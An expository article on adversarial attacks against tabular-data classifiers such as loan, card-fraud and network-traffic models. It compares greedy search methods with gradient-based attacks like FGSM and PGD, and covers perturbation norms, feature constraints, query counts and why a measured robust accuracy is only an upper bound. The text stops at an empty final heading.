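# Greedy search versus gradient-based attacks on tabular data

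## Adversarial perturbations of tabular data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Most research has dealt with images, where the alteration is a faint change to many pixels. In tabular data, each input is a row of a table, such as a loan application, a card payment or a record of network traffic, and each column (a feature) has its own meaning and unit. Lenders, hospitals and network operators use classifiers on such data. An evaluator tests how easily small changes mislead a classifier by running an attack, which is a search for permitted changes to a row that flip the prediction.

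Comparisons mostly cover two families of attack. Greedy search tries changes to single features and keeps the best. Gradient-based attacks compute the slope of the model's loss, a number that rises as the prediction gets worse, and shift many features at once in the direction that raises it. Greedy search needs only the model's outputs, while gradient-based attacks need a differentiable model and are poorly suited to integer and categorical features, which are common in tabular data.

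### A loan application as a row of numbers

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard et al., 2019), an early paper on the problem, describes a bank customer who enters false information because a model has advised the bank to refuse a loan. In a hypothetical application of this kind, the applicant asks for $20,000 over 36 months, reports an income of $45,000 a year, rents a home and has the credit sub-grade C3. The lender's classifier predicts a default, so the lender rejects the application.

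In credit data, loan amount and income are numeric features. The sub-grade is ordinal, since C3 is better than C4 but not by a defined amount. Home ownership is categorical and has no order. A classifier needs numbers for all of them. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) worked with about 396,000 loans from the American platform LendingClub and mapped the sub-grades A1 to G5 onto the integers 1 to 35, so that C3 becomes 13. This keeps the order but treats every step as equally large. For home ownership they used one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. With the categories "own", "mortgage" and "rent", a renter is encoded as (0, 0, 1).

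Dollars and grades are still on very different scales. Standardisation makes the scales comparable by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Incomes in the LendingClub data have a mean of $74,203 and a standard deviation of $61,638, so an income of $45,000 becomes −0.47. The $20,000 loan becomes +0.70. After standardisation, a step of 0.1 equals $6,164 of income or $836 of loan amount.

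Niewzwaag and colleagues used min-max scaling, another common choice, which maps each feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1. The largest income in their raw data is $8,706,582, and on that range a step of 0.1 would be about $870,000. They filtered out implausible values before scaling, so the range in their experiments may have been narrower. What counts as a "small" perturbation therefore depends heavily on the scaling.

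### The attack problem

Write x for the encoded row, y for its correct class, h for the classifier and δ for the change. In the formulation of Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the attacker looks for a δ that meets three conditions:

h(x + δ) ≠ y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ satisfies Ω.

The first condition is that the prediction is wrong. In the second, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest total change allowed. Ω is the set of feature constraints, the rules that any real row obeys, and a row that satisfies them all is a valid example. Some researchers replace the second condition with a cost budget, a limit on the total cost of the changes, for example in dollars.

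*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between bounded and unbounded attacks. A bounded attack fixes ε and tries to maximize the loss within that limit. An unbounded attack looks for the smallest δ that flips the prediction, with no preset limit on its size.

The definition implicitly assumes that the perturbation leaves the true class y unchanged. If the applicant invents a raise of $25,000, the chance of repayment doesn't change, and a classifier that switches to "accept" is wrong. If the raise is real, the classifier may be right to switch. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the reverse case, in which changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single field but gives a lender good reason to refuse. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness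 for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop the requirement that the true class stay the same. They count any feasible change that gets the attacker the desired decision within budget as a threat. This approach suits fraud, where the attacker controls both the facts and what the form reports, but is less suited to finding errors in the model.

### Measuring the size of a change

Evaluators usually measure the perturbation δ with one of four norms. L0 counts the entries that changed. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares (straight-line distance), and L∞ takes the largest absolute change.

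This example uses only two standardised features of the application, loan amount and income. If the applicant asks for $2,507 less and claims $24,655 more income, the perturbation is δ = (−0.3, +0.4). If the applicant leaves the loan amount unchanged and claims $30,819 more income, it is δ = (0, +0.5). The table compares both with a switch of home ownership from "rent" to "own" in one-hot columns.

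| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan −0.3, income +0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Income +0.5 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Rent" to "own" | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The first two changes are equally large under L2, but an L∞ budget of 0.4 permits only the first of them, and an L1 budget of 0.5 permits only the second. The choice of norm therefore favours some kinds of search over others. L0 and L1 favour attacks that concentrate on few features, as greedy search tends to do. L∞ favours attacks that move every feature at once, as gradient steps do, because changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

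Switching a category in one-hot columns changes two of them, because one 1 becomes 0 and one 0 becomes 1. The L2 size of the switch is therefore √2 if the columns are unscaled, whatever the categories mean. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could never make this change, though ticking a different box may be the easiest way to lie on a form. The number of changes counted also depends on convention. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) counts columns, so a category change counts as 2, while Dyrmishi and colleagues count features, so the change of employment status counts as 1.

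No norm settles how to compare changes to continuous and binary features. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, report a convention of using L∞ for continuous features, L1 for binary ones and L2 for a mixture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest L0 for binary features. Much of the work on tabular data uses L2, which can be computed over both kinds of feature but does not make a change in a dollar amount comparable to a change in a tick-box.

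### What makes an altered row valid

A slight change to a loan application may produce one that could not exist, whereas a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph. The 2021 framework provided a small formal language for the rules that valid tabular data must satisfy, and the 2024 paper sorts these rules into four kinds.

Immutable features are those the attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth. Which features count as immutable is a judgement about the application process. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their simulated applicants alter income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and utilisation, loan purpose and postal code, and kept all other features fixed. Bounds set the lowest and highest values of a feature; loans in the LendingClub data run from $500 to $40,000. A feature's type determines which values within that range are valid. For example, the loan term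 must be 36 or 60 months, and a one-hot block must contain a single 1. Silva and colleagues reject a row if a one-hot column holds anything other than 0 or 1, or if a block has two active categories or none.

Relations tie features to one another. For a loan of L dollars over T months at a monthly interest rate R, the instalment must equal

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

At 1 per cent a month, the monthly payment on the $20,000 loan is $664.29. An attack that lowers the loan by $2,507 but leaves the payment unchanged produces an impossible row, because the payment should have dropped to about $581. Freezing the immutable columns is not enough to preserve such relations between columns. For example, it does not make the debt-to-income ratio fall when the stated income rises.

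Simonetto and colleagues identified 19 immutable features, 94 bounds and 10 relations, 7 of them non-linear, in their version of the LendingClub data. They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one, against a neural network on 4,000 applications from the rejected class. PGD flipped 22.2 per cent of the predictions, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. On records of botnet traffic it flipped every prediction, but again produced no valid rows. The researchers also used a mathematical solver to look for a valid row close to each altered one. For the botnet data the solver always found one, but none of these repaired rows still fooled the classifier. Validity is therefore hard to add after the attack, at least for plain PGD on these two datasets.

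### Why "imperceptible" does not carry over

Image attacks use a perturbation budget as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Kireev and colleagues ask what imperceptibility could mean for a payment with two features, an amount and a device. It is not obvious whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 also has little reason to care whether anyone would notice the change.

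Ballet and colleagues reasoned that a loan officer checks some fields, especially income, more closely than others. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore weights each feature's change by its importance, estimated from the feature's correlation with the outcome. Its changes were 1.7 times as large in plain L2 as those of DeepFool, a gradient-based attack from the image literature, but consistently smaller in the weighted norm. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, proposed seven properties of imperceptibility, including closeness, the number of altered features and distance from the data's usual distribution, and noted that the field has no standard metric. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy observed in 2024 that nobody had tested these proposals against human judgement. Until someone does, a norm budget on tabular data is best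 treated as a convention for comparing attacks, not as evidence that a person would miss the change.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients if the model has any. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit candidate rows and see the model's outputs. Each evaluation of the model on one row is called a query. Intermediate cases exist, such as an attacker who knows the training data but not the parameters.

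A black-box attacker may see the model's scores or only its labels. With score access, the attacker might see a predicted default probability drop from 0.71 to 0.64 when the stated income is raised. The application is still rejected, but the attacker has learned that the change helped. With label-only access, the attacker sees "reject" both times and learns nothing until a change crosses the decision boundary. Greedy search usually relies on scores because it has to rank candidate changes that have not yet flipped the label. The graph-search attack of Kireev and colleagues assumes score access.

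Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume an attacker with full knowledge, because robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. The implication holds because a white-box attacker can use either a gradient attack or a score-based search. It does not extend to particular algorithms, since a gradient attack can fail on a model that a score-based search breaks.

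### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after an attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked rows whose prediction the attack changes as intended. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 applications correctly, and an attack on those 800 flips 300. Robust accuracy is then 50 per cent (500 of 1,000), and the success rate is 37.5 per cent (300 of 800). The two add up to 100 per cent only if the evaluator excludes the 200 initial errors from both counts, a condition that Dyrmishi and colleagues state.

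Papers define an attack's success rate differently, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows which rows it was calculated over. Silva and colleagues reserve "attack success rate" for attacks that aim at a chosen class, and use "misclassification rate" for the share of predictions that change at all, which can be calculated without knowing the correct labels. Ballet and colleagues count every changed prediction as a success. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy attack only rows of the critical class, such as rejected loans, and count an invalid result as a failed attack.

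### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for images, and the definition also applies to tables if permitted changes must satisfy the feature constraints. An attack tries only some of those changes, so it can prove that a row is not robust by finding a valid flip within budget, but its failure does not prove that the row is robust. Rows on which the attack fails still count as correct, which makes the measured accuracy an upper bound. In the example above, the model still classified 500 applications correctly after the attack, so true robust accuracy is between 0 and 50 per cent. If a second attack flips 200 of those applications, the upper bound falls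 to 30 per cent. The bound is valid only if every counted flip satisfies the budget and the constraints; an evaluator who counts impossible rows as successes can report a figure below the true one.

For a very small problem, exhaustive search can determine whether an adversarial example exists. If a loan applicant can change only the loan's purpose (say, ten options) and its term (two options), twenty queries cover every combination. If the stated income can also take any of 24,000 whole-dollar values, there are 480,000 combinations. Two more fields with a hundred values each raise the total to 4.8 billion for a single application.

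Random sampling is a poor substitute for adversarial attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas an adversary searches for it deliberately. Certification instead proves that no change within a norm budget can flip the model's prediction for a given row. As *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains, the share of rows that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

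Without such a proof, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the attack searches. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with a long run of PGD on image classifiers. For one classifier of handwritten digits, PGD's upper bound on robust accuracy was more than 22 percentage points higher than the new attack's under the same budget.

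## How greedy search attacks work

Greedy search builds an altered row one change at a time instead of testing every combination of changes. It scores each change by its immediate effect, so it can miss changes that help the attack only when made together.

### Coordinate Greedy

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a simple version, Coordinate Greedy, to generate altered examples for retraining spam filters and digit classifiers. In their set-up, f(x) is positive if the classifier labels row x malicious and negative if it labels it benign. The attacker starts from a malicious row x₀ and pays a cost c(x, x₀) that grows with the distance from it. Coordinate Greedy looks for the row with the lowest value of

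Q(x) = f(x) + c(x, x₀).

A change that lowers f by 0.3 at a cost of 0.4 raises Q by 0.1, so the search rejects it. With random restarts as the outer loop, the procedure is:

```
for each of L starting rows x:
    repeat
        choose a feature j at random
        if j is discrete:
            try every permitted value of j
            keep the value with the lowest Q
        if j is continuous:
            x_j ← x_j − τ · ∂Q/∂x_j
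    until Q stops improving
among the final rows with f(x) < 0, return the one with the lowest Q
if there are none, return x₀
```

For a discrete feature such as the loan's purpose, an update takes one query per option. For a continuous feature such as income, the update is a small step of size τ down the slope of Q along that feature. This step needs a gradient, so the original Coordinate Greedy is gradient-free only on discrete features. On a model without gradients, an evaluator can try a grid of values instead, as Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) did for card fraud in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Their version visits the features in random order and stops when a full pass brings no improvement.

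The search ends at a local optimum, a row that no single update improves. If all features are continuous and Q is smooth and bowl-shaped (convex), this is also the best row overall. Neural networks and tree ensembles rarely have that shape, so Li and colleagues restart the search from L random rows and keep the best result. In their experiments, the probability p_L of still missing the optimum after L restarts fell quickly towards zero as L grew.

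Q trades the classifier's score against cost at a fixed rate. An evaluator with a fixed budget can instead minimise f alone and reject any row whose cost exceeds the budget. Li and colleagues also tested this variant.

### Scoring every feature in each round

Coordinate Greedy picks a feature at random and optimises only its value. Forward stepwise search also optimises the choice of feature. In each round, it tries every value of every feature it has not yet changed and keeps the one change with the best score. It stops when the prediction flips or the budget runs out.

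Melo and colleagues ran both kinds of search against gradient-boosted decision trees trained on card payments. Forward search beat random sampling under nearly all cost limits, while coordinate search did so only under the loosest. However, forward search needs more queries.

*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a more thorough form of greedy search for categorical data such as network logs. The search tests each new feature together with every subset of the earlier changes, so it can drop an earlier change that no longer helps.

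### Counting the queries

Suppose that an attack can change d features, that each has m candidate values and that the attack may make k changes. The first round of forward stepwise search takes d·m queries. If the search never revisits a feature, the second round takes (d − 1)·m, and the total is

m · [d + (d − 1) + … + (d − k + 1)].

With 40 features, 10 values per feature and 5 changes, greedy search takes 10 · (40 + 39 + 38 + 37 + 36) = 1,900 queries for one row. The table compares this with other ways of searching the same space.

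| Search | Queries |
|---|---|
| Rank the features once, then choose values for the top 5 | 90 |
| Coordinate Greedy, one sweep of all 40 features | 400 |
| Forward stepwise, 10 randomly drawn features per round | 500 |
| Forward stepwise | 1,900 |
| Forward stepwise, re-testing subsets of earlier changes | 11,420 |
| Every combination of exactly 5 changes | about 66 billion |

Re-testing takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each change. A candidate in the second round needs two tests per value, and one in the fifth round needs 16. The total of 11,420 assumes that earlier changes keep their values, and it would be higher if the search also reconsidered them. In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) point to this growth and consider the method to need too much computation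 to be practical for rows with many features.

Some variants reduce computation by examining fewer features. Orsini and colleagues also offer a stochastic search that draws a random sample of features in each round. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) designed the 90-query method for text in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*. It masks each word in turn with a neutral filler, ranks the words by the effect on the prediction, and looks for replacements only for the top k. Tables have no obvious neutral filler, since an income of zero is itself informative. Bao and colleagues use gradients to shortlist influential features, then a bandit algorithm to choose among them. The bandit algorithm favours features that have worked well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

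The evaluator partly chooses how many candidate values to try. Income, for example, has thousands of possible values, so a search that enumerates them has to pick a grid. Kireev and colleagues note that a coarse grid makes the search faster but can miss adversarial examples that lie between its points. They report that their greedy attacks take thousands of queries, and that a single example can take seconds.

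### Best-first search

Forward stepwise search follows a single path and discards the alternatives at each step. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) place it in a wider family of search methods by treating the possible changes as a graph. Each node is a valid row, and an edge connects a row to one that a single permitted change can produce. Each edge is weighted by the cost of its change, so an altered row's cost is the sum of the weights along the path to it. The full graph is usually far too large to store, but the search builds only the parts it reaches.

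Best-first search explores this graph as follows:

1. Put the original row in a queue.
2. Take the row with the best score out of the queue. If the classifier gets it wrong, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, generate every valid row that is one change away. Discard those that exceed the budget or that the search has already expanded.
4. Score the remaining rows, add them to the queue and return to step 2. If the queue is empty, the attack has failed.

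The scoring rule and the size of the queue determine the kind of search. If the queue holds only one row, the search is greedy, because it discards every alternative to the best row. If the queue holds the best B rows, the search is a beam search. Kulynych and colleagues call the general procedure BF*, and Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy use that label for the attack in their comparisons.

Because every node is a valid row, the search cannot return an impossible loan application. However, if each edge changes only one feature, some valid rows can be unreachable. For example, a loan amount and its instalment have to change together, so no edge can change either one. Kireev and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features that do not depend on one another.

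Melo and colleagues instead let one move alter several columns. A fraudster who switches to another stolen card changes all the card attributes at once, and the attack then updates the features that summarise past payments. For example, if the attacker reduces the current payment from 100 to 50, the total for the last hour falls from 1,200 to 1,150.

### Universal Greedy: progress per dollar

When changes have prices, the change with the largest effect may be poor value. Kireev and colleagues' Universal Greedy attack ranks candidates by

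(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where v is the current row, t is a row one change away, f is the model's score for the class the attacker wants, and c is the cost of the change. The attack is a best-first search with a queue of one, so it always makes the change that buys the most progress per dollar.

In one of their scenarios, a card fraudster pays $0.10 to disguise the device, $0.20 for a new email domain and $20 for a different type of card. The effects in this table are invented for illustration.

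| Change | Price | Fall in fraud score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card type | $20.00 | 0.200 | 0.01 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Universal Greedy takes prices into account, so it changes the email domain first and, if the effects stay the same, the device next. A search that ignored prices would change the card first, and would pay $20 even when a few cents would be enough.

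The rule can also waste the budget. Suppose the fraud score is 0.65 and must fall below 0.50, and the fraudster has exactly $20. A new card alone would succeed, but Universal Greedy first spends $0.20 on the email domain and can then no longer afford the card. An implementation that checks every scored row for success would catch this case, because the first round scores the row with the new card, but the published pseudocode checks a row only when removing it from the queue.

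### Uniform-cost search

Uniform-cost search is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost adversarial example in the graph, but Universal Greedy is not. Uniform-cost search always expands the row with the lowest total cost so far, so by the time it reaches a misclassified row, it has already examined every row with a lower cost. It uses only the model's labels, not its scores. If it searches the whole graph without finding an adversarial example, the graph contains none.

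Kulynych and colleagues used uniform-cost search on a detector of Twitter bots. They assumed that a bot's owner could buy tweets and replies for $2 each, and likes and retweets for $0.025. For 70 per cent of the bot accounts, the search found purchases that would let the account evade the detector. The cheapest such purchases cost $35.70 on average and $281.60 at most. For the other 30 per cent, no combination of purchases in the graph would have worked.

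The disadvantage is that the search may have to expand a very large number of rows. Kulynych and colleagues consider a toy detector with two features, each of which the attacker can raise or lower in up to 30 steps. They bound the size of the graph at 4³⁰ nodes, which would take 36 years to search at a nanosecond per node. That bound is very loose because it counts different routes to the same row. Two features with 61 possible values each give only 3,721 distinct rows. But the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten such features give about 7 × 10¹⁷ rows, which would take some 23 years to search at the same speed.

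A* search reduces the work by ranking rows by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. It still finds the lowest-cost adversarial example as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. For a linear classifier, the distance from the row to the decision boundary meets this condition and is easy to compute. On the Twitter detector, A* expanded up to 32 times fewer rows than uniform-cost search. For non-linear models, an estimate that meets the condition can take much longer to compute.

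The researchers also tried a greedy version of A* that keeps only the best row at each step. When the attack only had to flip the prediction, it always found a minimum-cost example. When they also required the detector's confidence in the wrong answer to be at least 75 per cent, a few of its examples had costs up to 1.2 times the minimum.

These results favour greedy search partly because the target was a logistic regression, in which each feature adds separately to the score before a final order-preserving transformation. If all changes cost the same and the attacker may alter k features, the best choice is the k features with the largest individual effects, which forward stepwise search selects. Greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best choice for more complex models, although Kireev and colleagues found that the median Universal Greedy example cost no more than the cheapest one.

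### When two changes only work together

Suppose a classifier gives a loan application a rejection score of 0.80. The applicant can make at most two of three possible changes, A, B and C, and the score must fall below 0.50.

| Changes made | Rejection score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.78 |
| C | 0.79 |
| A and B | 0.66 |
| A and C | 0.68 |
| B and C | 0.40 |

Forward stepwise search makes change A first, because 0.70 is the lowest score that a single change can produce. In the second round it adds B, because that lowers the score to 0.66 and the alternative would lower it only to 0.68. The application is still rejected, and the budget is used up. B and C together would have lowered the score to 0.40, but the search never tests them as a pair because each has almost no effect on its own. An evaluator who relied on this attack would count the row as robust.

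Such interactions are common in models with decision rules. A tree might approve an application only if the term is 36 months and the loan is for home improvement. If an applicant meets neither condition, changing only one won't get the application approved. If neither change moves the score, the score gives greedy search no basis for choosing between them.

### The 1 − 1/e guarantee

For some objectives, greedy search has a proven minimum performance. Let g(S) be the fall in the rejection score after a set of changes S. The guarantee requires two properties. The function g must be monotone, which means that an extra change never makes the fall smaller. It must also be submodular, which means that changes have diminishing returns: if S is contained in a larger set T, then for any further change e,

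g(S ∪ {e}) − g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ {e}) − g(T).

If both properties hold and g of the empty set is zero, k greedy steps achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest fall that any k changes can produce. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…)

The loan example has increasing returns. Change C lowers the score by 0.01 on its own, but by 0.38 once B is in place. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and greedy search lowers the score by only 0.14 out of a possible 0.40, or 35 per cent.

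*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proved that the attack objective is submodular for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. That result does not hold for tabular models in general. Orsini and colleagues note that earlier optimality proofs for forward stepwise search assumed a classifier with non-negative parameters, an assumption they consider unrealistic.

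Even where the guarantee holds, it sets a minimum fall in the score and does not ensure that the prediction flips. If the best possible fall is 0.40, the guaranteed fall is about 0.25. That would leave the rejection score at 0.55, so the attack could still fail on a row that has an adversarial example. The guarantee also assumes that every change costs the same. Kireev and colleagues drew on methods for submodular problems with budgets when they designed Universal Greedy, but they do not claim a guarantee for arbitrary classifiers.

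### Restarts, wider beams and pair moves

Restarts only help if runs can differ, and forward stepwise search makes the same choices each time it starts from the same row. Coordinate Greedy draws its features at random, so its runs can differ. If it may make two changes in the loan example and keeps any change that lowers the score, it ends up changing the first two different features it draws. These are B and C in one run out of three, so the chance that ten runs all miss the pair is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent. The chance of finding the right pair falls quickly with more features. If 40 features all lower the score slightly and only one pair flips the prediction, each run has a 1 in 780 chance of finding that pair.

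A beam search keeps several partial solutions. If it expands the best two rows in each round, it keeps both A and B after the first round and finds the pair B and C in the second. A single queue with two places, ordered by rejection score, loses B, however, because the two rows that follow from A score 0.66 and 0.68 and push out B at 0.78. In the 40-feature example, a beam that expands ten rows per round needs up to 15,400 queries instead of 1,900, and it still misses a pair if neither member ranks among the first ten.

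Kireev and colleagues saw almost no difference between queue sizes of 1, 10 and 100 on payment data with a cost limit. However, their attacker could change only three features, which leaves few interactions for a larger queue to uncover.

Pair moves test two changes at once, so they find B and C immediately. But 40 features form 780 pairs, so with ten values per feature, the first round takes 78,000 queries. An evaluator can reduce this number by testing only pairs that plausibly interact, such as the loan's amount and term.

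An attacker can also run forward stepwise search first and then try swaps, each of which undoes one change and makes another. After five changes there are 5 × 35 × 10 = 1,750 possible swaps, fewer than the queries the search has already made. In the loan example, swapping A for C makes the failed attack succeed. Orsini and colleagues' search can make the same correction in its third round, when it tests B and C together without A.

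## How gradient-based attacks work on tables

Greedy search queries the model for every change it considers. A gradient-based attack on a differentiable model needs only one forward and one backward pass to get the slope of the loss along every feature. But slopes describe only very small changes, and many features of a table can change only in jumps. Tree ensembles give no useful slopes, because their output is flat except where it jumps.

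### One step: FGSM

Write L(x) for the model's loss on row x and g for its gradient, the list of slopes g₁ to g_d. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

An L∞ budget lets every feature move by up to ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when each feature moves the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

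The best step depends on the norm. Suppose the loss in the earlier example has a slope of −0.6 for standardised loan amount and +0.8 for standardised income, so it rises if the applicant asks for less or claims to earn more. The table shows the best step under each norm for a budget of 0.5.

| Norm | Best step | Loan | Income | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Full budget on every feature | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.70 |
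| L2 | In proportion to the slopes | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Everything on the steepest feature | 0 | +0.5 | 0.40 |

The L1 step changes a single feature, as greedy search does, but picks the feature by its slope without testing the change. The L∞ step changes every feature with a non-zero slope, even if the benefit is small. All three estimates assume that the slopes stay constant throughout the step, which is true of a linear score but not of a neural network.

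### Many steps: PGD

PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the row to the permitted region. For an L∞ budget, Π clips each feature to within ε of its original value. For an L2 budget, Π scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε, so (−0.6, +0.8) becomes (−0.3, +0.4) under a budget of 0.5.

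PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, which makes it less likely to end at a poor local optimum. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is nearly the same attack but starts from the original row. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, while the five-change greedy search described earlier takes 1,900 queries.

### Steps that are too small or too large

PGD refines FGSM, so it ought to be the stronger attack. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the opposite on two cybersecurity datasets and varied the step size to find out why. They measured the attacks with the Robustness Index, the model's accuracy under attack averaged over all budgets up to a maximum:

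RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^{ε_max} Acc(ε) dε.

If accuracy is 0.90 without an attack, 0.60 at half the maximum budget and 0.30 at the maximum, joining these points with straight lines gives an index of 0.60. A lower index means a stronger attack.

The target was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, with two hidden layers. The researchers standardised the features, set the maximum L∞ budget to 0.30 and gave PGD ten steps. The table shows the results for UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic. FGSM scored 0.713 on this dataset. The table's middle column shows ten times the step size, capped at the budget.

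| PGD step size | Farthest a feature can move | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 (default) | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

Rajhans and Khawarey blame the projection, but their explanation can't be right. They say that ten steps of 0.01 overshoot a small budget such as 0.033 and that clipping then keeps PGD from reaching the boundary, while at 0.30 the steps add up to exactly the budget. Clipping actually puts an overshooting feature on the boundary, which is where FGSM would put it. And ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, only a third of 0.30. Starting from the original row, the default PGD could not reach the boundary at six of the ten budgets in the experiment.

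The results fit this simpler explanation. PGD beat FGSM only at 0.05 and 0.10, the two step sizes that can cover the whole budget. The same settings would cause the problem on any data, although the paper describes it as specific to standardised tabular data. The paper recommends ten steps of ε/10, which is only just enough, because a feature reaches the boundary only if its slope keeps the same sign throughout. These are single runs on one network per dataset, so the difference between 0.679 and 0.674 means little.

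Steps can also be too large. In TabAttackBench, He and colleagues found that BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tables, fell as the budget grew. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, it dropped from 100 per cent to about 40 per cent. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the drop means the search was failing, not that the model had become more robust. The drop disappeared when the researchers cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20.

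### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD maximise the loss within a budget. Other gradient-based attacks look for the smallest change that flips the prediction. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current row, with score f(x) = w·x + b and a decision boundary at zero. The shortest way to that boundary is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

If w is (−0.6, +0.8) and the application is 0.5 short of approval, δ is (−0.3, +0.4). On a non-linear model, DeepFool repeats this calculation until the prediction flips. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) instead minimises ‖δ‖ + c · z(x + δ), where z falls as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. It searches for a value of c that flips the prediction with as little change as possible.

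LowProFool adapts this approach to tables. It minimises the weighted size ‖v ⊙ δ‖, where v holds each feature's absolute correlation with the outcome and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A change to a feature with a correlation of 0.1 therefore counts a fifth as much as an equal change to one with a correlation of 0.5. Features with low correlations often also have less influence on the prediction, which helps explain why LowProFool needs larger changes than DeepFool. It works only on continuous features and has no mechanism for preserving relations between features.

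### Rounding and one-hot columns

Gradient steps produce fractional values, which many columns of a table cannot hold. For example, an applicant who owns a home is encoded as (1, 0, 0) for "own", "mortgage" and "rent", and an attack moves the three columns to (0.62, 0.55, 0.10). The classifier may approve this application, but nobody can submit it because the new values don't match any category. Setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 restores the original category, and the classifier may then return to its original prediction.

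Rounding changes the category only if another one-hot column overtakes the one that started at 1. The smallest move that makes the two columns equal lowers one by 0.5 and raises the other by 0.5, which has an L2 size of 0.71. After rounding, a change of category has an L2 size of 1.41. If the L2 budget is below 1.41, a fractional move on unscaled one-hot columns therefore either disappears in rounding or becomes a change that exceeds the budget.

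Whole-number features cause the same difficulty. If the standard deviation of recent credit enquiries is 0.9, a step of 0.3 standard deviations changes 2 enquiries to 2.27, which rounds back to 2. Rounding after every step can keep the feature at its original value, because no single step is large enough to change it. If the attack rounds only at the end, it can increase the model's loss using fractional values that rounding then removes.

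The slopes can also mispredict the effect of changing a category. At (1, 0, 0), the estimated effect of switching from "own" to "mortgage" is the slope for the second column minus the slope for the first. This estimate is exact for a linear score. For a neural network, it is reliable only for small changes, and switching categories is a large one, so the loss may fall even when the estimate predicts a rise. Greedy search avoids this problem because it scores the row with the new category.

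### Relations and unequal scales

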